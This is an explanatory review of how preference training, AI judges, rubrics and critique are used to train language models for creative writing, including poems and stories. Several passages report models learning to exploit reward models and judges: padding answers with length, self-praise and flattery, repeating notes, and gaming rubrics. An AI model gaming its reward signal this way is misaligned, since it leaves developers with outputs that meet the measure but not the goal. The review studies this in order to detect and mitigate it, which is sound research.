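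Fein and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training different kinds of model on the same pairs. Ordinary reward models and generative models that only named the winner both reached about 78% accuracy. When the generative models first wrote out reasons in imitation of GPT-4.1, their accuracy fell to 72%. This is evidence against having a judge imitate another model's reasons, although it might do better with reasons it learned through reinforcement learning.

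Other results suggest that training data matters more than architecture. Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a general model, on about 100,000 pairs of stories, which raised its accuracy at picking the best of four stories from 53.5% to 75.0%. GPT-4o, the best existing model they tested, scored 66.3%.

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve the reasons a generative reward model gives for its judgements. It used 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of them with human-written critiques. A second model learned from these critiques to list the points a good critique should cover, and the reward model earned extra reward for covering them correctly. With Gemma 3 12B as the starting point, accuracy on LitBench rose from 67.0% to 69.6%. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs reached 69.3%, so better reasons added almost nothing for these stories. They helped more on a separate test of writing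 quality, where the new method scored 65.2% and DPO 61.8%.

The new model still fell well short of the 78% that Fein and colleagues reached with a smaller one. Its training data mixed pairs from LitBench with code, mathematics, safety and general conversation. In the same tests, UltraRM-13B, an older reward model that only gives scores, reached 69.8% on LitBench, while a 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 model reached 65.1%. These results don't explain why one RM-R1 model did so well on WritingPreferenceBench, but writing out reasons can't be the whole explanation.

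### Human stories against machine stories

Judges have particular trouble when a pair contains one text by a person and one by a model. LitBench's main test has no such pairs because all its stories are by people, and WritingPreferenceBench has none because all its texts are by models.

In the test by Xia and colleagues, a model picks the best of four stories, so random guessing would score 25%. Several well-known reward models scored below that, the lowest at 14.9%. In 509 of the 1,133 sets, the right answer was a human story alongside three machine-written ones. A model that never picked the human story in those sets and guessed in the others would score about 14%.

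One common method of scoring stories with a language model was right in 94% of the sets with only machine stories, but in 54% of those where the human story was the right answer, which is still about twice what guessing would give. The 94% is probably too high, because the method was tested partly against the opinions of other AI judges. Four AI judges had proposed the ranking for most of the machine-only sets, and their ranking was kept if the people checking it couldn't decide.

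The labels for the human stories have a different weakness. The researchers presumed that the human story was the best of the four and asked people only to confirm it, then dropped 91 sets in which they were unsure. People who know the expected answer are more likely to agree with it. The gap between 94% and 54% is wide enough that judges probably favour machine writing, but its exact size is unreliable.

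*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) reports a similar bias from a better-designed study. People and an AI judge rated the creativity of 100 stories by amateurs and 100 by language models without knowing who wrote them. People rated the two groups almost equally, with averages of 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the machine ones. The AI judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every machine story a perfect 5.

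If a judge gives every machine story full marks, its scores can't be used to choose the better of two, though it might be able to choose if asked to compare them directly. Its scores for the human stories were not much more informative. Their rank correlation with people's scores was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

The judge also tended to give higher marks for originality to stories whose words were easier for it to predict. This resembles the typicality bias of human raters, although part of the effect may come from the judge's preference for machine-written stories, which tend to be more predictable. Replacing people with AI judges would not necessarily remove the pressure towards familiar writing, and might increase it.

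Xia and colleagues found that correcting the bias can create another. They first trained their reward model with human stories as the chosen texts and machine stories as the rejected ones. Its accuracy on their test was below 30%, apparently because it had learned to recognise human prose by superficial features. In the final version, many of the chosen texts were written by a model that had been given the human author's continuation. Even then, the stories the reward model picked varied more in sentence length than the correct answers did, so it may have been treating that variation as a sign of quality.

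### Two studies of poems

Two 2025 studies of poems seem to contradict each other. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (Ma, Yao and Haensch, 2025), six small open models wrote about 15,000 poems in the Tang dynasty style, which has strict rules for tone and rhyme. Each model then scored all the poems, including its own. Two scholars of classical Chinese poetry rated 50 poems from each of the three models that the other models had scored highest.

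The AI judges had scored the three models almost equally. The scholars gave Qwen's poems an average of 4.53 out of 5, Gemma's 3.76 and DeepSeek's 3.72. They gave Gemma's poems only 1.72 for keeping to the rules of sound, because the poems often broke those rules and sometimes contained English words. The AI judges missed these faults completely. Their scores for imagery and structure had almost no correlation with the scholars' (0.10).

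Adding more judges didn't help, because all six overlooked the same kind of fault. The study is limited because only one scholar rated each poem and no judge had more than about 16 billion parameters. A larger model might notice the broken rules, and a simple program could check for many of them. Still, these were among the most objective faults a poem can have, and the judges did no better on matters of taste.

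Sawicki and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion with a method based on the consensual assessment technique, in which experts rate works independently. They used 90 poems by people, 30 each from the magazine *Poetry*, from smaller magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem, and from an online forum for beginners. In an earlier study, non-experts had tended to rank the beginners' poems highest, and their quality ratings correlated at −0.33 with the ranking of the venues. The correlation was 0.87 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.82 for GPT-4o.

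The models ranked 15 poems at a time, five from each source, and the researchers averaged about 17 rankings for each poem. When the models instead sorted poems one at a time into the three groups, Claude was right 60% of the time and GPT-4o 52%, compared with 33% for guessing. As with a panel's average, a correlation of 0.87 is weak evidence that any single label is reliable.

The poets' names may also have helped the models. The technique calls for anonymous works, but the prompts asked the models to list each poem by author and title, so the models apparently had the names. Someone published in *Poetry* is more likely to appear in a model's training data than someone on a beginners' forum.

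Another result suggests that Claude wasn't applying the criteria it was given. One prompt asked which poems were least like others Claude had seen, and another asked which were most like them. Claude ranked the poems from *Poetry* highest both times. It seems to have reported its general impression of each poem, whatever the question was. That impression matched the editors' choices well, but it wouldn't help a developer who wanted separate labels for originality.

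How much the poems differed may partly explain why the two studies disagree. Sawicki and colleagues compared published poets with beginners, while Ma and colleagues compared models following similar instructions, which is closer to a DPO pair. *POEMetric* fits this pattern, since Gemini's judgements showed nearly the same wide gap between human and model poems as the experts' did. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) reports an intermediate result for poems by models trained in different ways. An AI judge's scores correlated with one person's at 0.74 for 30 poems and at 0.89 for 30 meeting summaries, where the judge could check the facts.

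### Training on a judge that is right three times in four

The better AI judges of stories are right about 75% of the time. How such a judge affects training depends less on its accuracy than on which answers it gets wrong.

Random mistakes cancel out over enough labels. Suppose instead that the judge always prefers a rhymed poem to one in free verse, but is otherwise always right. If half the pairs contain one of each, and the free-verse poem is better in half of those, the judge is right 75% of the time. But DPO will still use its labels to train the model to stop writing free verse. Asking the judge again doesn't help because it gives the same answer every time.

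A judge's reasons can help show what kind of mistakes it makes. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons models gave for their choices with those of human experts. In one example, both o3 and the smaller o3-mini correctly chose the second of two sets of advertisements. The experts had noticed that the first set left out the product's name and exceeded the length limit. o3 gave both reasons, while o3-mini praised the second set's emoji and clear labels. Even the best models gave only about 40% of the experts' reasons. The researchers then trained a generative reward model, rewarding it for correct reasons as well as correct choices. When they used it in RLHF, the resulting model's creative writing improved by 7% on a standard benchmark.

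Systematic mistakes matter more as the language model gets better at finding texts the judge likes. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of a poem's quality and an unrelated error, both following bell curves with the same spread. The judge then picks the better of two poems 75% of the time. If a model writes 16 poems and the judge picks one, the chosen poem will on average be 1.25 standard deviations better than the typical poem, compared with 1.77 for a perfect judge. Its error will also be 1.25 standard deviations higher on average, so it will have much more of whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

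The poems still improve in this simple case, but in real training a model can often keep increasing the error long after it has run out of ways to increase quality. For example, it is easier to make a story longer than better. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a model trained for creative writing against an ordinary reward model. Its answers were 45% longer than those of a similar model trained with a generative reward model, and over a fifth of what it wrote was unnecessary explanation or praise of the writing.

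Developers can detect this by checking the model with a second measure not used in training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model to write short stories and compared its reward with its score on a separate creative writing benchmark. If the reward keeps rising while the benchmark score falls, the model is exploiting the reward model. The proposed remedy uses a large language model to look for new tricks during training and a smaller one to check each story for them.

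Better judges can delay or perhaps prevent the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against judges that didn't reason soon learned to exploit them, while models trained against reasoning judges also earned better scores from a stronger judge. But the stronger judge was a language model too, and a trick that works on one may work on another. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025), a small model generally wrote better when trained with an AI judge's verdicts than with a reward model's scores, so a simple judge can still be useful.

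DPO gives the language model fewer chances to exploit a judge than reinforcement learning does, because it trains on fixed pairs. But a judge that always chooses rhyme produces unanimous labels, which push the model towards rhyme without limit. If developers then use the same judge to label new poems from the trained model, those labels can reinforce the bias further.

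## Can the preference method be changed to reward variety and originality?

Researchers have changed DPO so that a model's stories become more varied with little loss of measured quality. They either give unusual texts more weight in training or choose the pairs differently. There is much less evidence that the writing becomes more original, and none of the main experiments asked people to judge poems.

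### One person's taste

*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes an early experiment that avoided disagreement between raters by having only one. From November 2019 to January 2020, Gwern rated GPT-2's poems and music and used the ratings to try to improve them. DPO did not exist yet, so Gwern used OpenAI's published code for RLHF with PPO.

Gwern gave up on the poems after a few rounds. Most resembled modern free verse, with no metre or rhyme to check, so Gwern had to judge them by their meaning. This was slow, and each poem had different faults. Gwern doubted that a reward model could learn to detect so many faults from choices alone.

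The music experiment got further. GPT-2 wrote folk tunes in a text notation, and Gwern listened to about ten seconds of each tune in a pair before choosing the better one. After 23 rounds and more than 40 hours of listening, Gwern had 7,429 ratings, counting each tie twice. In a final blind test, Gwern preferred the trained model's tunes to the original model's in 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44%. The test gave no sign that training improved the tunes, and chance alone would produce a result at least this far from half about one time in ten.

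Gwern mainly blames a shortage of ratings, since OpenAI had needed up to 60,000 for some tasks. The reward model learned so little that PPO soon exploited it, for example by repeating one note for most of a tune. A script had also added about 18,000 ratings by failing broken or repetitive tunes. Gwern suspects that these trained the reward model to detect errors in notation instead of good music.

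The two tunes in a pair usually had nothing in common, so a choice between them revealed little about the reason for it. Gwern suggests comparing pieces that share a long opening and then diverge. This would suit DPO well, because the opening lines that two poems share have the same probability in both and cancel out of the margin, so training acts only on what follows.

Gwern was the only rater, so differences between people's tastes can't explain the failure, although his own choices may have varied from day to day. But GPT-2 was very small by later standards, and the poems were never properly tested.

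### Giving unusual winners more weight

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, multiply DPO's loss for each pair by a number that measures how unusual the chosen text is:

> loss = −deviation(chosen) × log σ(margin)

A text's deviation is its average distance in meaning or style from the other texts written for the same prompt. A program rescales these distances so that the most typical text gets 0 and the average is 1.

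With only the two sea poems, the method would change nothing, because each is as far from the other as the other is from it. Suppose there is also a second rhymed poem, much like the first:

| | Distance from first rhymed poem | Distance from second rhymed poem | Distance from free-verse poem | Average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rhymed poem | – | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Second rhymed poem | 0.2 | – | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
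| Free-verse poem | 0.6 | 0.7 | – | 0.65 | 2.5 |

If a reader chooses the free-verse poem over the first rhymed one, the pair now counts 2.5 times as much in training as it would in ordinary DPO. The pair has a weight of 0, and so no effect, if the reader chooses the rhymed poem.

The weights can also overturn a majority. Suppose 80% of readers prefer the second rhymed poem to the free-verse one. Out of 100 votes, the rhymed poem gets 80 × 0.5 = 40 points and the free-verse poem gets 20 × 2.5 = 50. With β at 0.1, ordinary DPO's target would multiply the odds of the rhymed poem over the free-verse one by about a million, while the weighted version's target would divide them by about 9. When the data hold only one verdict per pair, as here, the weight changes only how strongly that pair influences training compared with others, not the target.

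Chung and colleagues trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on 421,330 stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, treating the story with more votes as the better one. At least half of the 95,805 prompts had only two stories, so for those the method was the same as ordinary DPO.

The best model's stories were almost as varied as the human ones, and their quality scores were close to GPT-4o's. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports a 23% gain in diversity and a 5% loss of quality. The quality scores came from a reward model trained on Reddit votes, and their rank correlation with the real votes was only 0.51. The reward model also scored the human stories lower on average than stories by GPT-4o and other assistants.

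Five of the paper's authors then compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them:

| | Weighted DPO | GPT-4o | Weighted DPO | Ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the best story | 68% | 24% | 50% | 34% |
| Is more varied | 100% | 0% | 62% | 26% |

The weighting made the stories more varied than ordinary DPO did, but its lead in quality over ordinary DPO could be due to chance. Much of the advantage over GPT-4o probably came from training on human stories, since the ordinary DPO model was also more varied than GPT-4o. The judges read only summaries of the stories, so they were comparing plots. A summary of a poem would leave out most of what makes it good or bad.

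One prompt was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." GPT-4o's four stories were all about someone nervous in a new position of power. The weighted model wrote about a young bear prince, a president who can't bring himself to take a life, a couple sheltering from a storm, and a child who meets spirits while diving. No king appears in the one-sentence summaries of the last two. The method rewards stories for differing from other stories, and a model can make them differ by ignoring the prompt.

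The method also needs many texts per prompt. When the researchers allowed at most four stories per prompt, quality fell, probably because too many good but typical stories had a weight of 0. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored the quality but reduced variety somewhat.

### Choosing rarer texts for the pairs

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps DPO's loss but changes how the preference pairs are chosen. The model writes many texts for each prompt, and a reward model scores them. Developers often pair the highest-scoring text with the lowest. The new method instead uses the rarest of the high-scoring texts as the preferred one and the most common of the low-scoring texts as the rejected one.

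A setting called ρ determines which texts count as good or bad. If the scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, texts with at least 7 points are good and texts with at most 3 are bad. When ρ is 0, the method is the same as pairing the best texts with the worst.

One way to measure rarity is by the probability the model assigns to a text. The chosen text is then the least probable of the good ones, which directly counteracts typicality bias. But the reference model will often assign the rejected text a much higher probability than the chosen one, and in practice DPO seldom reverses that ranking.

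In the first test, the models invented characters, each with a name, a city of birth and a job. The original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, called more than 10% of its characters Astrid. When the researchers kept generating new pairs during training, an average of 8.5% of the details were distinct after ordinary DPO and 54.1% after the new method. The quality scores were almost the same.

For stories, the paper reports 74.6% more diversity than DPO and 6.4% lower quality. The models listed five words that might appear in a story with a given title, rather than writing the story itself. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. The new method's lists contained 58 different words, including "ethereal", "enigmatic" and "prophecy", but much of this wider vocabulary is standard in fantasy writing.

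The researchers then gave the lists to the original model, which wrote a one-paragraph story from each. Stories written from the new method's lists used 15% more distinct words than those written from DPO's lists, and their quality score was 2.3% lower. They used only 6% more distinct words than stories written from the original model's own lists. The gain in variety was much smaller in the stories than in the lists.

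Chung and colleagues also tried this way of choosing pairs on their Reddit stories. It usually produced slightly higher quality scores but less variety than their own weighting.

### Adding scores for novelty and surprise

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extend the weighting to four qualities of the chosen text:

> loss = −(a × diversity + b × novelty + c × surprise + d × quality) × log σ(margin)

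Each score runs from 0 to 1, and developers set *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* according to what they want to encourage. Diversity is the average distance from other preferred answers to the same prompt. Surprise is how improbable the text is according to another language model, and quality is a reward model's score.

The novelty score is based on how far apart in meaning a text's words are. It is the size of the difference between this figure and the average for other answers, so a poem whose words are unusually closely related can score as high as one whose words are unusually scattered.

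The data came from psychological tests of creativity, in which people had rated more than 200,000 answers. The researchers kept only answers on which all raters agreed, and paired two answers only if their ratings clearly differed. They acknowledge that this filtering may hide real differences of opinion. Filtering poems this strictly could remove most of the data. The final 42,058 training samples came mostly from tasks such as imagining the consequences of an event or proposing a scientific hypothesis. Fewer than 4% were stories, and none were poems.

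Each model improved most on the trait it was trained for, with little loss in its quality score. But the tests for diversity, novelty and surprise used the same formulas as the training, so a model could score well by learning the quirks of those formulas. The tests included poems, but only automatic measures scored them, and the paper averages the results with those from other tasks.

In 320 comparisons, people judged only the endings of unfinished sentences. They were asked to choose the more creative ending, not the one they would rather read. They found the model trained for diversity, novelty and surprise more creative than GPT-4o and a model trained with ordinary DPO. Adding the quality score made it slightly less successful. For a sentence about what happened at a sleepover, GPT-4o wrote about a fort of pillows and fairy lights, while the model trained for surprise wrote the less predictable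 "Operate on each other to implant a permanent adrenaline gland."

Ordinary DPO on the same data already beat GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on most of the automatic measures, so much of the improvement may have come from asking raters about creativity. Developers could ask raters the same question about poems without changing the loss, although readers would still disagree about which poem was more creative. Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that the models trained for creativity were more likely to produce toxic text, even when nobody asked for it.

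### Pairs with a checkable difference

Labels are more reliable when the two texts differ in a way that an editor or a program can check. *Weaver* (2024) describes a family of writing models. Its developers asked professional writers and editors for principles of good writing, such as keeping a story's point of view consistent. The developers then paired each text with an altered version that broke one principle, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the original. They expected this method to produce fewer wrong labels than an AI judge would, because language models are poor literary critics.

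The same method would work for rhyme. In the rhymed sea poem, changing "have gone away" to "have sailed for home" leaves "grey" without a rhyme. The original certainly rhymes better, and a program could make thousands of such pairs for rhyme or metre. But the two texts in each pair would be nearly identical, and DPO is most likely to reduce the probability of both texts when they are similar.

Such pairs would also teach only rhyme. Language models already follow set forms fairly well, and they tend to rhyme when they shouldn't. Developers would need to mark the rhymed version as better only when the prompt asks for rhyme, and add pairs in which they mark free verse as better because the prompt asks for it.

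A program can check part of what makes a pun, because puns depend on words that sound alike. Researchers in Japan trained a small Gemma model to turn ordinary sentences into puns, using people's puns as the chosen texts and the model's own attempts as the rejected ones. They used a version of DPO designed to stop the chosen texts from losing probability. After this training, a rule-based program recognised 57.9% of the model's sentences as puns, up from 50.0% after supervised fine-tuning alone. The sentences also kept less of the original meaning. The program checks for repeated sounds, so the result doesn't show that the puns became funnier.

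### Rewarding a group of texts

Variety can only be judged across a group of poems. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) adapts DPO to compare groups of texts instead of individual ones. A Llama model with eight billion parameters wrote better fiction after this training than after ordinary DPO, according to the paper's quality scores.

Several newer methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a group of answers that a program can compare. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses a determinantal point process, a mathematical measure of how little the answers overlap. In the simplest case, two texts with similarity *s* score 1 − *s*². Two identical poems score 0, two with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.19, and two with a similarity of 0.2 score 0.96.

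*Creative Priming* (2026) compares its own method with one that multiplies an answer's quality by its diversity. An excellent poem with a quality of 0.9 but a diversity of 0.1 would score 0.09, while a fair one with 0.5 for each would score 0.25, so the model would learn to write more like the fair poem. A version of this method also rewards distance from what the original model would have written.

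Other researchers try to widen the model's range before they reward anything. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes training a base model further on varied creative writing, then applying reinforcement learning. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) teach an assistant to insert a marker into its writing that makes the next passage more like a base model's. Raters found the results more creative than the ordinary assistant's in 70.3% of cases. The method uses no preference pairs, which suggests that developers may be able to recover some of the lost variety without changing DPO.

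### Is a varied set of poems an original one?

Measures of diversity can miss similarities between texts. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the openings and emotional course of models' creative writing became less varied even when the training was designed to preserve diversity. A program could also rate ten poems about a pier, a lifeboat and other seaside subjects as very different even if they all ended with consolation.

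The measures also make the wrong comparison. They compare a poem with others for the same prompt, or with what a language model expects, whereas readers compare it with the poems they know. An imitation of Emily Dickinson would stand out among 16 typical chatbot poems about the sea, but anyone who had read Dickinson would find it derivative. A sonnet can also score as ordinary because its subject and vocabulary are familiar, even though it may contain an original thought.

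The three adapted forms of DPO reward an unusual text only if it wins its comparison or gets a high score. They also give some protection to unusual texts that lose. Under the weighting by Chung and colleagues, training changes little when a typical poem beats a strange one. Lanchantin and colleagues reject the most common of the bad texts, so they usually don't penalise the strange ones. This could help preserve a minority's taste, but none of these methods will make the model more likely to write the kind of original poem that readers at first reject.

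More variety is still useful to a reader who is willing to choose. Gwern's successful attempt to finish the Empson poem began with ten possible directions. A model that can produce ten really different directions gives the reader a better chance of finding a good one, though the reader or another model still has to pick it out.

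## What can take the place of pairwise votes?

Developers can score writing against a rubric, train a reward model on an expert's written criticism, or have a model imitate published literature. Imitation has the best evidence from human readers, who preferred the writing of a model fine-tuned on authors' books to that of trained writers imitating the same authors. Some of the other methods still use pairwise comparisons at some stage, and with all of them developers must decide whose taste the model should learn.

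### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a written list of criteria, each worth points. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfalls to avoid, and gives each a weight. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an AI judge gives each criterion no credit, half credit or full credit and explains its decision in a sentence or two. *Writer-R1* (2026) applies rubrics to writing, with a judge that scores each criterion in turn and suggests improvements.

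Suppose a poet writes the following rubric for a short poem about the sea in winter, and a judge applies it to the two sea poems:

| Criterion | Points | Rhymed poem | Free-verse poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: evokes the sea in winter | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Important: has an image readers won't expect | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Optional: the last line changes the earlier ones | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pitfall: ends with easy consolation | −2 | 1 | 0 |
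| Total | | 3 | 8.5 |

Dividing each total by the maximum of 9 gives rewards of 0.33 and 0.94. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several poems for the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each poem's reward with the group's average. The average here is 0.64, so training makes the free-verse poem more likely and the rhymed one less likely. Developers could also use the totals to choose preference pairs for DPO.

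A rubric records why one poem scored higher, which a preference label leaves out. It can also include different criteria for an elegy and a limerick, and a judge can apply it to any number of new poems. But a rubric only moves disagreements about taste from the poems to the criteria. If another poet replaced the criterion about an unexpected image with "has a rhythm readers will remember", the rhymed poem would score 6 and the free-verse poem 5.5.

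Models can also exploit a rubric. *AMARIS* (2026), a system that revises rubrics during training, checks answers for keyword stuffing, flattery and unnecessary length. It then decides whether the rubric needs a patch to close a loophole or a higher standard. Under the rubric above, a model could earn the three points by putting a bizarre image in every line. The poet could add a pitfall for that, but would have to keep reading the model's poems to find other exploits.

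Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used rubrics to train its Kimi K2 model. The Kimi website lists mathematics and competition coding as typical of tasks with checkable answers, and research reports as writing that developers usually consider uncheckable. For writing and other subjective tasks, K2 compared its own answers in pairs, judging them on criteria such as clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. Two further rules penalised answers that opened with a compliment or explained their own merits.

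Moonshot acknowledged that its criteria could favour confident answers where doubt would be better. The criteria also suit an assistant better than a poet, since the free-verse sea poem is neither direct nor especially clear. K2 won 85% of its creative writing comparisons on a public benchmark, but an AI judge chose the winners, and the result doesn't show how much the rubrics contributed compared with the rest of K2's training.

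### Poets at $150 an hour

Some developers pay poets to write the criteria. Brendan Foody runs Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help AI laboratories train and test their models. In *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler recorded in October 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him why Mercor had advertised for poets at $150 an hour. Foody answered that a poet only has to teach a model something once, and the model can then use it with billions of people.

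Foody compared the poets' work to a professor writing a rubric for students. A poem might gain marks for evoking a certain idea and lose them for saying something else. He conceded that this is harder for poems than for essays, because a request for a poem leaves so much open. Mercor wants its poets to agree with one another to some extent, but not so much that they miss unusual cases.

Cowen objected that, according to Kant, no rubric can capture taste. If Mercor needs people of taste to write its rubrics, the most important part of their taste may be what they can't write down. Foody replied that laboratories could instead show such people two answers at a time and have them choose, until the model learned their preferences. This would still be pairwise voting, but with different voters. Their labels would probably be more reliable, since readers with training in writing agreed much more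 than general readers did when they compared prose, but the labels would still omit the reasons for each choice.

Cowen also asked Foody whose side he takes when most people prefer a chatbot's poems and people with taste think them worse. Foody said it depends on the goal. Mercor usually considers what the heaviest users of AI products want, and lets the laboratories decide the balance. When choosing experts, he would prefer people whose writing attracts many readers to poets who have merely spent a long time in school. If a laboratory followed this advice, it might pay experts $150 an hour for judgments that match the general public's taste.

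Mercor makes money when laboratories hire experts, so Foody has a commercial reason to present rubrics and expert raters as essential. In the interview, he gave no evidence that the poets' rubrics had improved any model's poems.

### Criticism in place of scores

The best test of rubrics for fiction suggests that they help, but written criticism helps more. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to write stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, took the place of a human expert and gave each story detailed written feedback and a score out of 100.

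Training the small model directly on Opus's scores raised its average by 39 points, but this took about 150,000 gradings, more than any human expert could provide. The researchers therefore used a copy of the small model as the grader and tried several ways to make the copy's scores more like those of Opus. They measured how much of the 39-point gain each method achieved.

| How the small model learned to grade | Gradings by Opus | Share of the possible gain |
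|---|---|---|
| Only the instructions given to Opus | a few, to check progress | 8% |
| Rubrics | about 3,000 | up to 35% |
| Fine-tuning on Opus's feedback and scores | about 7,500 | about 80% |
| The same, with more feedback | about 50,000 | 100% |

Opus wrote each rubric after seeing ten stories with its own grades and the small model's. The researchers generated 20 rubrics and combined the three that agreed best with Opus. Nearly all the improvement came from the first set of rubrics. New ones didn't help much once the story model had learned to exploit that set.

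Fine-tuning worked better, provided the grader learned from Opus's comments. A grader trained only on the scores became useless within 200 training steps of each update, because the story model had learned to write stories that the grader rated highly and Opus did not. A grader trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both. A critic's reasons seem to give a grader useful information that scores don't, which is also an argument against relying on preference labels without reasons.

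However, Opus is a single rater, and its scores are fairly stable. They typically varied by four or five points when it graded the same story repeatedly, whereas a panel of poets would probably disagree far more. Opus also judged the final stories, so the experiment measures how well a small model can learn Opus's preferences, including any bias towards machine-written prose. Opus scored every story during training, but this better feedback didn't prevent mode collapse. The model's stories eventually became too alike, and Ye and Benton had to stop training early.

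### A reward model for stories

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Alibaba, introduces a generative reward model that compares two continuations of a story. The model generates an analysis of their coherence, originality and emotional effect before choosing one. Real writers supplied the test labels.

The researchers began with more than 4,000 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters, who had recorded only their choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote an explanation for each pair. The researchers kept an explanation only if Gemini made the same choice with the stories in either order and that choice matched the screenwriter's. Only about 1,400 pairs passed. The researchers trained the reward model to imitate these explanations, then trained it on other pairs by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong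 one. Several AI judges had unanimously labelled some of these pairs.

On 500 new pairs, the reward model agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 60.0% for Gemini and 54.1% for an ordinary reward model of the same size. The last figure is surprisingly low, because Fein and colleagues had found that ordinary and generative reward models predicted Reddit votes equally well. The gap here may therefore depend on the data or on a weak comparison model. The paper is also inconsistent about the source of its training labels, which its appendix attributes to AI models.

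Li and colleagues then used the reward model to train a 72-billion-parameter story-writing model, which had already been trained on a large collection of stories. For each prompt, the story-writing model produced several continuations. The algorithm picked one at random as a reference and gave each of the others +1 if the reward model preferred it to the reference, or −1 if it didn't. The training signal was therefore still a set of pairwise votes, but they came from the reward model and compared newly written stories.

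People compared the results on 300 prompts:

| Trained story writer against | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A version trained with an ordinary reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

In these readers' opinion, reinforcement learning clearly improved the stories. The choice of reward model also mattered, since the model still won 62.7% of comparisons against a version that differed only in using the ordinary reward model. But each prompt came with characters, earlier events and an outline of what should happen next, so the model had much less to invent than a poet does. The researchers didn't compare their method with DPO or test it on poems.

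### Fine-tuning on an author's books

For literary prose, the evidence currently favours examples to learn from over ways to measure success, though Foody told Cowen that laboratories gain more from the latter. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of living authors, with no votes, rubric or reward model.

They bought the books of 30 authors and made a separate model for each author. A program divided the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, and GPT-4o described what happens in each one. Each model then learned to write the original passage from its description and the author's name. *Llama 2* had found that supervised fine-tuning is limited by the skill of the people hired to write examples. Published books raise that limit because their authors weren't contractors hired to write examples.

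The study's 28 trained readers also wrote the excerpts that competed with the models' work. They earned $75 per excerpt, had no time limit and never judged their own work. The brief for both people and models included 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed account of what the new excerpt should contain. Before fine-tuning, the researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with this brief alone, on 50 authors.

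| How often readers chose the model's excerpt | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better writing, brief alone | 27% | 57% |
| Better writing, after fine-tuning | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, brief alone | 29% | 51% |
| Closer to the author's style, after fine-tuning | 74% | 80% |

The paper reports the results for the brief alone as odds ratios, which can make the preferences look stronger than they were. The ratio for trained readers' judgements of writing quality was 0.13, which the paper describes as roughly an eightfold preference for the human writers. But this ratio divides the odds of choosing the model by the odds of choosing the human, which squares the ordinary odds. These readers chose the human excerpt a little under three times as often as the model's.

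The trained readers' preference for the fine-tuned model's writing was modest, at 58% with a margin of error from about 52% to 63%. If a majority vote among general readers had been the only measure, a developer would have judged the models better than the human writers from the start and might not have tried to improve them further.

Trained readers preferred the fine-tuned models' excerpts partly because fine-tuning had removed the usual signs of machine writing. A detection program identified 97% of the original models' excerpts as machine-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned models'. Trained readers had tended to reject excerpts that the detector flagged. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards. GPT-4o had already been through preference training, so its clichés evidently weren't permanent. The study didn't measure whether the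 fine-tuned models' excerpts were more varied.

The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because the authors and models changed between tests. For the 30 authors in both tests, the share of readers who thought the model's writing was better rose by a median of 13 percentage points, and it rose for 24 of them. Models trained on more of an author's text did no better.

The task also suited the models. The human writers had to imitate someone else's voice, and the brief specified what would happen in the passage. An excerpt of up to 450 words doesn't need the structure of a novel. The experiment also included no poems. A poem often depends on what the poet chooses to notice, such as the chained deckchairs, and a brief like this would have supplied that detail.

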